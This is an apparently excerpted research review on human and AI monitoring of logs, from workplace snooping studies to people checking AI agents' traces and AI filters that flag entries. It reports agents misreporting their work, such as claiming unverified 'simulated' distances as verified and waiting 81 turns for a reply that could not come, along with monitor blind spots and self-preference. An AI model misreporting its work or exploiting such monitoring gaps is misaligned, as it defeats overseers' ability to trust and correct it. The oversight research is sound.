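The program's designers accepted many misses to avoid false accusations. It reported only about $108 of theft per restaurant per week, and managers believed the real losses were considerably larger. Accepting those misses may be a good trade for someone who has to act on the reports. The managers received a short list they could mostly trust, while the imaginary reader of the 2,000-entry log had to investigate about 40 false alarms for every real problem. The managers also weren't typical non-experts, since all those the researchers interviewed had worked as servers and knew how servers steal.

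### A warning the same night

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial of email warnings at a large academic medical centre. The trial followed 444 employees whom the centre's monitoring system had caught opening a patient's file without permission. The researchers randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email that night saying that the system had identified the access, that no work-related purpose was known, and that unauthorised access violates patients' privacy. The other 225 received no email.

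Over the seven-month trial, 2 percent of the employees who got the email did it again (4 people), compared with 40 percent of those who got no email (90 people). The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomised, but the text describes random selection. The description of the statistical test also mentions hospitals' Medicaid costs, in wording apparently left over from another study. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap this large. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring to hospitals.

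The control group improperly opened files another 326 times, and in 313 of those cases the employee returned to the same patient's file, perhaps to follow the progress of a relative or an acquaintance. The trial therefore shows that a warning stops people from going back to a file, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would open a different one. It also can't show whether the emails deterred colleagues who had never snooped.

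The email may have worked partly by informing people of a rule. The hospital forbade staff to open even a family member's file without written permission, and some may not have known this or may have thought nobody minded. In Ghosh's experiments with an AI model, a plain rule also worked better than a notice about recording. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warning alone was enough, although employees had good reason to fear discipline later.

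The timing of the warning probably mattered too. In the control group, 88 of the 326 repeat violations took place within ten days of the first violation. A warning that arrived 90 days after the first violation would have come too late to prevent about 270 of the 326. A hospital that reviewed its log once a quarter could identify the same employees but prevent far fewer violations.

### Threats of dismissal

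After the audit of the accused man's file, South Australia's health department tried to deter snooping by announcing that it would sack anyone it caught in future. SBS's *SA patient record snoops to be sacked* reports that over the previous year the department had disciplined six clinicians and sacked two for opening other patients' records. Later, from September to November, it sacked three people and disciplined four, and another resigned before the department had substantiated the allegations, according to SBS's *More snoops at SA Health*.

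That is eight cases in a quarter, compared with eight in a year before the threat, not counting the 13 from the original audit. Snooping may have continued despite the threat. But the department had also promised to publish quarterly figures and may have started looking harder, so snooping could even have fallen while the number caught rose. Without a steady rate of checking, we can't tell which happened from the counts.

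The threat didn't end the problem. In *Curiosity killed the career*, Guthrey mentions a 2024 investigation into 18 of the department's staff who had opened the records of the police commissioner's son after his death. Guthrey also describes a worker in Melbourne who lost her job for looking up a former state premier. She had to press a button to get past a restriction on the file. She said she had seen colleagues look up family or friends, and that "everyone does it". Someone who believes this has little reason to expect punishment, whatever the official policy is.

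A survey at one medical centre in Taiwan suggests that monitoring and punishment may partly substitute for each other in deterring staff. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* reports that the more closely employees felt the hospital was monitoring their computer use, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to follow the privacy rules. The survey used a convenience sample and measured only intentions, which are a poor guide to whether staff will look up a neighbour's record.

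### What monitoring does to workers

Monitoring seems to have improved performance in the restaurants, but it doesn't usually do so. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples with a total of 23,461 people. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring made people work better, and monitoring increased stress whatever form it took. Workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

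Another meta-analysis from the same year, by Siegel, König and Lazar, found small correlations between monitoring and both stress (0.11) and counterproductive behaviour at work (0.09). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in stress between people. The correlation with counterproductive behaviour was slightly positive, whereas an employer that monitors people to prevent misconduct would hope for a negative one. This may be because employers monitor more where misconduct is already common.

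The restaurants differed from most monitored workplaces in ways that may explain their better results. The program looked only for a few kinds of theft, so honest servers had little to fear from it. Servers who stopped stealing could also make up the money through tips. Average tips rose slightly, and servers with no recorded theft got about two more hours of work a week. A call-centre worker whose employer times every break gets no comparable benefit. Even in the restaurants, some managers worried that accusing people would cause resentment and lower productivity.

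### What successful reviews had in common

In both the restaurants and the email trial, software checked every entry for something specific. It produced few false accusations, and in the trial the hospital later confirmed every violation. Each flag came with an employee's name, so the follow-up could be as simple as an email or a quiet conversation. The South Australian audit achieved something similar with little software because it covered only one patient.

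Only the hospital trial isolated one of these conditions, the last step of telling employees that their violations had been detected. Both groups had the same log, rules and monitoring system, and the system detected violations equally well in both. But nobody told the employees in the control group, and 40 percent of them broke the rules again.

The response didn't have to be harsh, but it did have to reach the person responsible, and preferably soon.

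There is less direct evidence that making a particular person responsible for the review helps. The restaurant program sent its report to a manager who ran the place and could talk to the staff, while many of the Minnesota hospitals didn't act on flags at all. A report addressed to nobody in particular would probably go unread, but neither study compared reports with and without a designated recipient. Assigning responsibility can also fail when the recipient would rather not know. A manager who depends on a popular server, or a department head whose best surgeon has been looking up an ex-wife's records, has a reason to ignore a flag.

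## Experiments in which people check the record of an AI agent's work

A manager may have a reason to ignore a flag, but a participant in an experiment usually doesn't. In the experiments closest to log review, researchers gave people an AI agent's trace and its final answer, and asked whether the answer was right. People caught about half of the wrong answers, even though they knew they were supposed to check and could usually look things up. These experiments are few and small. Studies of trained annotators and experts help show how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of training.

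### A pizza, some tuna recipes and an aquarium

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies from Microsoft Research in February 2026, all using Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser. The participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with AI agents, so they were probably better prepared than the average user.

In the first study, twelve people each ran three tasks at the same time, as a busy person might. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could watch the agent, change its plan, take over the browser or try again, so they were doing some live supervision as well as reading the trace.

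The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipe list and ten of twelve at the aquarium calculation. These figures measure how the person and the agent did together, not how often people missed errors, because a person could notice an error and still fail to get it fixed.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two people noticed this, one because the system had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

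Someone reading the log later would have trouble finding the residency assumption, because the agent made it by leaving a box on the website unticked. At the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. It seems to have made whichever assumption required the fewest clicks.

Some people noticed a problem but accepted the result anyway. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another got five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. It's hard to say whether that person missed an error or changed their mind about what they wanted. Ticket prices at the aquarium varied by day, and the three people who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Counting missed errors means assuming that everyone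 wants the same answer, which wasn't true of these users.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant mentioned earlier believed a log entry about three items when the cart held two.

### Shorter versions of the trace

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three ways to summarise it. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display gave a written justification of the answer with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

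Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then checked finished tasks. For each display they saw one right answer and two wrong ones, and they could always open the original trace.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

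The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23, so the best and worst displays differ by six judgments. Each display also had its own tasks, and the flowchart may have had the harder ones. People using the specification spent longer on the wrong answers and went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may have come from that extra reading.

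The researchers made these summaries by hand and followed the trace even where it was false. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the specification showed a tick for that requirement. This is realistic, since software that summarises a trace may have no other information, but it means that a user who trusted the ticks was relying on the agent's own account of its work.

On average, participants ranked the original trace last for general preference, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first. People apparently understood that they needed the detail but didn't enjoy reading it.

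### The same errors, with more confidence

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin's team combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement led to the relevant screenshot and line of text. Twelve new participants checked four finished tasks with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

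Participants judged 73 percent of answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 77 percent with the new display. Each figure covers 48 judgments, so they were right 35 and 37 times. The paper doesn't report how many errors they caught, but it gives average confidence ratings for each kind of judgment, and only one set of counts fits both those averages and the overall ones. The table shows these derived counts, with average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

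| Judgment | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Caught a wrong answer | 13 times, confidence 3.5 | 13 times, confidence 4.2 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 times, confidence 3.6 | 11 times, confidence 4.8 |
| Accepted a right answer | 22 times, confidence 5.0 | 24 times, confidence 4.7 |
| Rejected a right answer | 2 times, confidence 1.5 | Never |

People therefore caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54 percent, with each display. The whole difference between 73 and 77 percent comes from two right answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary trace.

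People who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking 3 minutes 50 seconds on average instead of 4 minutes 31 seconds. But the display also raised the average confidence of people who missed an error from 3.6 to 4.8. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were much less sure when it was wrong than when it was right, so an employer could have sent the hesitant approvals to a second reviewer. The new display left people about equally confident in both cases, so hesitation no longer helped identify wrong answers. This comparison includes only 11 missed errors per display, and the result could easily be different in a larger study.

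The hit rate is uncertain too. Even if all 24 judgments were independent, 13 catches would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 33 to 74 percent. The rate would probably be lower in everyday use. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and people tend to miss more problems when problems are rare. Many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which is a good way to check an answer but is little evidence of how well they read the trace. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort at home.

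An average check with the ordinary trace took just under four minutes, so checking 20 such tasks a day would take about 78 minutes, and few people would have that much time. Someone who spent ten minutes a day checking would get through two or three of the 20 tasks. If they caught 54 percent of the wrong answers in the tasks they checked, they would find about 7 percent of all the wrong answers.

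*HANSEL* reports a similar experiment with 14 people, eight of whom said they didn't use the agent mode of their AI tools. They checked eight answers from web agents, half of them wrong, and had to supply the right answer if the agent hadn't. They reached the right answer in 42 of 56 trials when they had an ordinary chat window, source links and a step-by-step trace, and in 46 of 56 when they had a tool that reopened the relevant web pages as the agent had left them, including its searches and filters.

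These totals include the answers that were already right. Assuming that equal numbers of people checked each answer with each tool, and that nobody replaced a right answer with a wrong one, participants corrected 14 of 28 wrong answers with the chat window and 18 of 28 with the live pages. If some people did replace right answers with wrong ones, participants must have corrected more wrong ones than this. So the correction rate with the ordinary chat window is at least 50 percent, close to the 54 percent from Microsoft. The live pages also cut the average time for a correctly answered task from 168 to 130 seconds.

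The tool probably saved time because most of a trace is irrelevant to checking the answer. Before the experiment, the *HANSEL* researchers went through 96 traces and marked each step a person would need to see to verify the result. Only a quarter of the steps qualified, about three of the twelve in an average trace. The rest included loading a homepage, scrolling, and searches that led nowhere.

### Why a sensible process is convincing

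When people in the flowchart study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another wrote that the steps seemed logical.

A good plan can still produce a wrong answer. To work out what the aquarium passes would save, a careful person would look up the ticket prices, add them up for four visits, and find the difference between that total and the price of the passes. The agent can follow the same plan and get the wrong answer because it made up one of the prices. A reader who compares the agent's steps with what they would have done finds no difference. This may be why people caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which shows the plan most clearly but gives the least detail.

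Looking at the process does help when the plan is missing a step. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent was supposed to find a review by someone with a child but never checked whether the reviewer had one. A flowchart makes such a gap easy to see, but it can't show that the agent read the wrong number off a page.

Evidence could also mislead people. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because each claim had a supporting screenshot, although they didn't always look at all the screenshots. In the study of the combined display, people often checked the arithmetic, or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed an error somewhere else. This partial checking probably made them feel that they had checked the answer. One participant pointed out that citations also lead the reader to the sources the agent used and away from others that might disagree.

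*When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes how people behaved when they could look at a list of an agent's actions next to screenshots. The most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and what it did. A reader can catch this by comparing each description with its screenshot, but participants typically checked whether the final screenshot matched the result they expected. That check is quick and reasonable when the result is visible on the last page, but it wouldn't reveal an extra purchase made halfway through.

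Some participants also overlooked the step where an error began because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself later, as agents often do.

### Following a model's written reasoning

Many traces include the reasoning that a model wrote while it worked. Readers naturally treat this text as an explanation of how the agent got from one step to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of the text mattered.

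Researchers had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve simple maths problems. They then picked a sentence from the reasoning, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the picked sentence again. If its meaning changed, the model had depended on the deleted sentence. They repeated this for each earlier sentence to find which ones had an influence. Participants saw four earlier sentences and had to choose the only one that had influenced the picked sentence.

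Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 of these questions each. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. More education or experience with AI made no clear difference. Even when at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40 percent of the time.

In one example, a problem about a man who runs several 60-metre sprints, the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made the model write something else. Deleting the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, changed nothing, though a reader might well choose that sentence as the cause.

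Failing this unusual kind of question doesn't show that people can't spot bad reasoning. The 60 metres also appeared in the original problem, so the model could still find the number there after the researchers removed one mention of it. A reader who thought the number came from the problem was right. The models had also solved every problem correctly, so there was no wrong answer to catch.

The result matters more for a reviewer who wants to know why an agent did something. Suppose an agent mentions a low price and then good reviews in its reasoning, and then orders the wrong cat food. The owner may conclude that the agent cares too much about price and tell it to ignore price next time. But according to Levy and colleagues, people are barely better than chance at identifying such influences, at least for these models and one sentence at a time. The owner can see from the log that the order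 was wrong, but should be much less sure why.

### Evidence that the agents ignored

A reader can notice that two lines of a trace contradict each other without knowing how a model works. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of the runs, or 72 percent, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trace before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

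Wang and colleagues use another case as an illustration. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report is unremarkable on its own, but a person who remembered the renamed account would understand at once that no reply was coming.

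The log therefore often contains the information needed to catch an error, which is encouraging for after-the-fact review, but the reader has to connect the right entries. In most of the runs, the error occurred in the first fifth, and the visible failure typically came much later. Someone who reads only the end of the log, or a sample of separate entries, would probably see only one side of the contradiction.

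In the other 28 percent of runs, nothing in the trace before the failure contradicted the error. A reader could still catch these errors with outside knowledge, such as knowing that the aquarium is closed on Mondays, but not by checking whether the trace was consistent.

The 72 percent is provisional, because an AI model did the annotation and Wang's team didn't have people repeat it. Earlier researchers had marked the decisive mistake by hand in 88 of the runs. In 59 percent of those, the model placed the start of the trouble within one step of the mistake they had marked, although the two labels are defined slightly differently. The study also covers only failed runs. Successful runs may contain many contradictions too, and then a reader who flagged every contradiction would raise many false alarms.

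Using only a text search, the team found that in 26 of 58 longer runs, the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Human labelers had earlier blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs, most often the one that browsed the web. That agent may well have made a real mistake earlier in the run, but anyone who took the last line of the log for an agent's conclusion would have misunderstood how the run ended.

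### What trained annotators agree on

For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three computer science students mark the errors in 50 failed agent runs totalling 1,373 steps. The students had first practised on other traces, and they had to cite specific evidence for every error. Their agreement was 0.54 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two people. When they judged what later happened to each error, agreement fell to 0.38.

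These students often disagreed about whether a given step was wrong, even though they knew that every run had failed, took the job seriously and had rules to follow. An untrained owner working alone may never find out that another careful reader of the trace would have disagreed.

The researchers counted an error only if all three students had marked it independently. They still found 381 errors, or between seven and eight per run. Only one error in each run was the critical one that led to the failure. The agent later repaired 62 percent of the others, and 31 percent persisted to the end. The rest had no effect, as when an agent miscounted some search results and never used the count.

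Overall, the agents had fixed more than half of the errors in these failed runs. A reader who finds a mistake in a trace must therefore also check whether it still matters, which can mean reading everything that follows. It was reasonable for participants to expect an agent to correct any given mistake, but they would have been wrong about the critical one.

Qi and colleagues also had annotators look for only the critical error in a larger set of runs. This time the annotators knew exactly how each run had failed and could see suggestions from three AI models. Agreement was very high, at 0.91, on customer-service tasks, which averaged 29 steps. It was 0.67 on coding tasks, which averaged 120 steps. The coding figure leaves out the hardest cases, because the researchers dropped the 24 runs, out of 110, in which no two of the three annotators had chosen the same step.

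Five professional agent developers reported similar trouble in interviews for *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). They found it difficult to locate errors in long conversations between agents.

### Experts who check an AI's judgment

Expertise in the subject might help more than practice with traces. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched twelve videos and rated each from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing, before seeing the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them about the planted errors.

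The experts clearly disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the sound scores. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were off by two points and 55 percent of those off by four. Roughly four in ten of their objections were to sound scores, even though about a quarter of the scores in this comparison were wrong, far more than one would hope to see in practice.

These people had seen the whole video and had already formed their own opinion, advantages that the reader of an agent's log usually lacks. They had a background in teaching but weren't experts in every subject. In a video about cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. All twelve had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

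The experts rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They did so 21 percent of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent when it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad score without changing their own. The experts had rated the video before they saw the AI's score, so the best response to a false score was usually to keep their own. The study therefore doesn't show what they would do if the AI's score took effect unless someone objected, which is closer to the position of a person reviewing an agent.

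Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, followed a scientist through real work. At a US national laboratory, one scientist directed a team of AI agents that operated an X-ray instrument, analysed the data and chose what to measure next. Over three sessions, the scientist caught 12, 12 and 26 percent of the errors that the specialist agents made. (A separate lead agent coordinated them.)

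These percentages are best read as a rough measure of how much of the error-catching one expert did on a team that was also checking its own work. They are not hit rates, because the count includes only errors that someone eventually corrected, and another agent may have fixed an error before the scientist had a chance to see it. The scientist was also supervising live, with a lot else to do. An AI model worked out from the transcripts who had caught what, and human annotators who checked samples of its reconstructions confirmed between 62 and 86 percent.

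The problems the scientist caught are more informative. In the third session, the smallest distance between measurements was supposed to be 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist saw on a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid and asked about it. An agent then found the fault in the code. The scientist noticed other problems the same way, including an orientation value that looked odd on a map.

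In Luthra and colleagues' work, the agents were good at searching code and logs, and the scientist was useful mainly for checking the output against what it should look like. Someone without technical training can do something similar for everyday tasks by opening the shopping cart or calendar instead of reading the record of what the agent did. But the scientist had a dedicated agent that kept drawing plots, and most people's agents don't come with one.

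### Asking people specific questions

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) at Oregon State University adapted the US Army's after-action review to improve how people assess an AI. The Army developed the review as a structured discussion of what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen, and why. The study predates today's AI agents by a few years.

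In one experiment, 65 people who had experience with strategy games but had never taken a class in AI completed a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, then watched an AI lose a simplified version of StarCraft 2. The game paused at two of the AI's decisions, and participants saw a diagram of the moves it had considered and what it expected to happen after each one. The diagrams contained ten known faults. In one, the AI predicted that its opponent would have two soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them and each building makes one per round. Anyone who knew the rules could in principle see that this was impossible.

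About half of the participants simply looked for problems and described them. The others followed the review procedure, which required them to say what the AI had done, why they thought it had done so, and what they would change. They also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and they could label each problem.

| Average per person | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
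|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten known faults found | 8% | 23% |
| Share of reports that matched a known fault | 12% | 18% |

People who followed the procedure seem to have understood the diagrams better, since they reported twice as many problems and their reports were more accurate. Some of the improvement could have come from a greater willingness to report things, but that would normally make reports less accurate. The experiment can't show whether the questions, the fixed order or the labels caused the improvement, because the same people got all three.

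Even with the procedure, the average participant missed more than three-quarters of the ten known faults, and about four in five of their reports didn't match any of the ten. Some of these unmatched reports may have described real weaknesses, since the researchers had told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem.

Khanna and colleagues studied an AI that plays a game, and the diagrams look nothing like a web agent's trace, but the questions would be easy to reuse. A person reading the line "Booked Tuesday at 9:30" could ask what the agent did, why, and what they would have wanted instead. The last question is the most useful in this case because answering it would remind them that they had asked for an afternoon time.

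This kind of review would also be slow. Participants spent at least ten minutes on each of the AI's two decisions. At that pace, reviewing a coding session of 59 actions, the median mentioned earlier, would take almost ten hours. An owner could reasonably review the two or three actions that spent money or deleted something this way.

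## Whether AI filters and summaries make non-experts better reviewers

Spending ten minutes on an action makes sense only if someone has already picked out the few actions that deserve it. The usual proposal is to let a second AI read the whole log and show a person the entries that matter. The design normally has five parts:

1. **Scoring.** An AI model reads every entry and estimates how likely it is to be a problem.
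2. **Threshold.** Entries that score above a chosen level go to the person, and the rest do not. Software that selects entries in this way is called a filter.
3. **Summary.** The model describes each selected entry and explains why it may be a problem.
4. **Decision.** The person judges whether the entry really is bad and what to do about it.
5. **Sample.** The person also reads some randomly chosen entries that the filter did not select, to find out what it misses.

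Suppose 20 of the 2,000 entries in the example log are bad. The filter flags 90 percent of the bad entries and 2 percent of the harmless ones. The person then reviews the flagged entries, recognises 60 percent of the bad ones and wrongly objects to 10 percent of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Bad entries | Harmless entries | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 20 | 1,980 | 1% |
| Selected by the filter | 18 | About 40 | 31% |
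| Judged bad by the person | About 11 | About 4 | 73% |

Together, the filter and the reviewer find 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent of the bad entries. Someone with the same hit rate who spent ten minutes reading random entries would find about 5 percent, or one of the twenty. But the reviewer can't raise the total above 90 percent, however carefully they read, because the filter doesn't show them two of the bad entries.

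A person who accepted every flag would catch 18 of the 20 bad entries, compared with 11 for the careful reader. At this stage a person can only remove flags, and the careful reader removes about 36 of the 40 false alarms along with seven real problems. That trade is worthwhile if acting on a false alarm means cancelling a dental appointment the user wanted, but it may be better to act on every flag if that only means sending the user a question.

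The filter also makes bad entries much more common in what the person reads, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. Passing the filter multiplies the odds that an entry is bad by the filter's hit rate divided by its false alarm rate, here 0.9/0.02, or 45. But if the log contained only one bad entry, the share of bad entries would rise from 0.05 percent to just 2 percent, and people still miss many bad entries at that rate. The harmless entries that get through also look the most suspicious, so they may be harder to judge than ordinary entries.

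Lowering the filter's threshold can reduce the detection rate. Suppose the filter then catches 95 percent of the bad entries but also selects 10 percent of the harmless ones. The person gets 217 entries instead of 58 but can read only 160 in ten minutes, and the detection rate falls to 42 percent.

Reading the original 58 entries takes less than four minutes, which leaves time for a random sample of about 100 of the other 1,942. Two of those 1,942 are bad, so the person will find one about every 16 days. If they find none in a month, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three missed entries a day, which means the filter's hit rate is at least 85 percent. This estimate is useful, but the person could take weeks to notice if the filter suddenly got worse.

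### How researchers build and check such filters

Researchers who test AI agents already use AI to read logs, because a test score doesn't show how an agent got its result. An agent may pass by finding the answers online, or fail because a tool was missing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets out four principles for this work. Researchers should decide what they want to learn, make sure the log contains enough information to judge it, check the AI's labels against human ones, and only then relate the labels to the agents' scores.

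They demonstrated the method on the airline part of τ-Bench, a test in which agents act as customer service staff. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and tasks where the more capable agents did relatively badly. They then gave two AI models the instructions, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, but not the score, and asked whether the agent's answer should have counted as correct. They also checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty, with problems such as ambiguous instructions or official answers that broke the airline's own policy. On the remaining tasks, agents had an average 40.0 percent chance of succeeding five times out of five, compared with 20.8 percent on the full set.

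The logs also contained evidence of a weakness that was not visible in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into improper refunds and other favours about four times as often.

An obvious objection is that the AI reader can be wrong too, so someone has to check it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This seems right for a question like "Did the agent delete a database?" but is less convincing when what counts as an error depends on what the user wanted. Their method also relies on experts to refine the question and check the labels. An agent's owner can't be expected to do this, so the company that supplies the filter would have to.

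Dubois and colleagues describe some ways these AI readers go wrong. They sometimes report things that are clearly not in the log, so they should have to cite the passage. They can lose track of material in the middle of a long log, which is a reason to split it up. But an agent that refuses a task at first may complete it later, and a reader given only the early part would miss that. Some models also favour the output of models similar to themselves, so a filter built on the same model as the agent might accept the mistakes it was meant to catch.

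### When the AI is better than the person

Having a person review what an AI filter selects combines human and AI judgment, and such combinations have a mixed record. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

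The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on both of these:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell when the AI was wrong, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not, and they sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. A non-expert reading an agent's log is probably more like the second group, except when the question is what they asked for.

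Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents search for new studies and extract the results. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, and the pattern is similar. People with AI help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies also tested the AI by itself. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. That is encouraging for filters, which divide the work like this, but the comparison can't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

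*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 analysis, argues that people need a chance to learn how to adapt to the AI, for instance through feedback. People who review logs seldom get such feedback.

### Giving people only the doubtful cases

An AI can decide the cases it is sure about and pass the rest to human reviewers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 factual sentences that an AI had written. A second AI searched the web and judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed.

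The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority verdict of several people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI only 60.5 percent. Using the people's verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when people could also see the web evidence the AI had found. Practice may account for part of that second gain, because some of these people had taken part in earlier rounds.

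Like the log filter, this arrangement limits how much human reviewers can improve the results. The published figures imply that the AI was confident but wrong about roughly 125 sentences, which no person saw. Even perfect human judgment on the other 280 would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5 percent.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a wider range of safety questions, such as whether an AI was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three people judged 62.5 percent of the items correctly and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3 percent, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 percent.

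None of the methods they tried came close to this. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, and even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than relying on the better of the two sources. The models' confidence was a poor guide to when they were wrong. Confidence was a fairly good guide in Jain's experiment, perhaps because the AI had been built for that single task. A filter for agent logs has to deal with shopping, banking and code, so the less encouraging result is probably more relevant.

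### Evidence and verdicts

An AI can point the person to something they can check, such as a price on a web page, or give a verdict, such as "this payment is fine." Jain and colleagues compared the two by showing different groups different parts of the AI's output on the doubtful sentences.

People who saw only search results and quotations were right more often than unaided people when the AI's verdict was right (79.3 against 71.3 percent), and did no worse when it was wrong (64.0 against 61.5 percent). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right up to 86 percent of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Overall, adding the reasoning and verdict did not improve accuracy.

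In a later round, when the participants had more practice, quotations no longer made a difference on the doubtful sentences. They were also less accurate with the full output, including its verdict and confidence, than with no help.

Shi and colleagues found the same weakness with two other kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three possible answers from the AI, each with a short reason. In the other, the AI split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

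| Accuracy | Without help | Three possible answers | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong | About 36% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe agent plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. They also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans, and judging those plans is the closest of these tasks to reviewing an agent. Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. On one set of questions about AI lies, people picked the correct answer only 11 percent of the time when the AI's preferred answer was wrong but the list included a correct one. The researchers caution that these are comparisons between groups and don't prove the help caused the difference.

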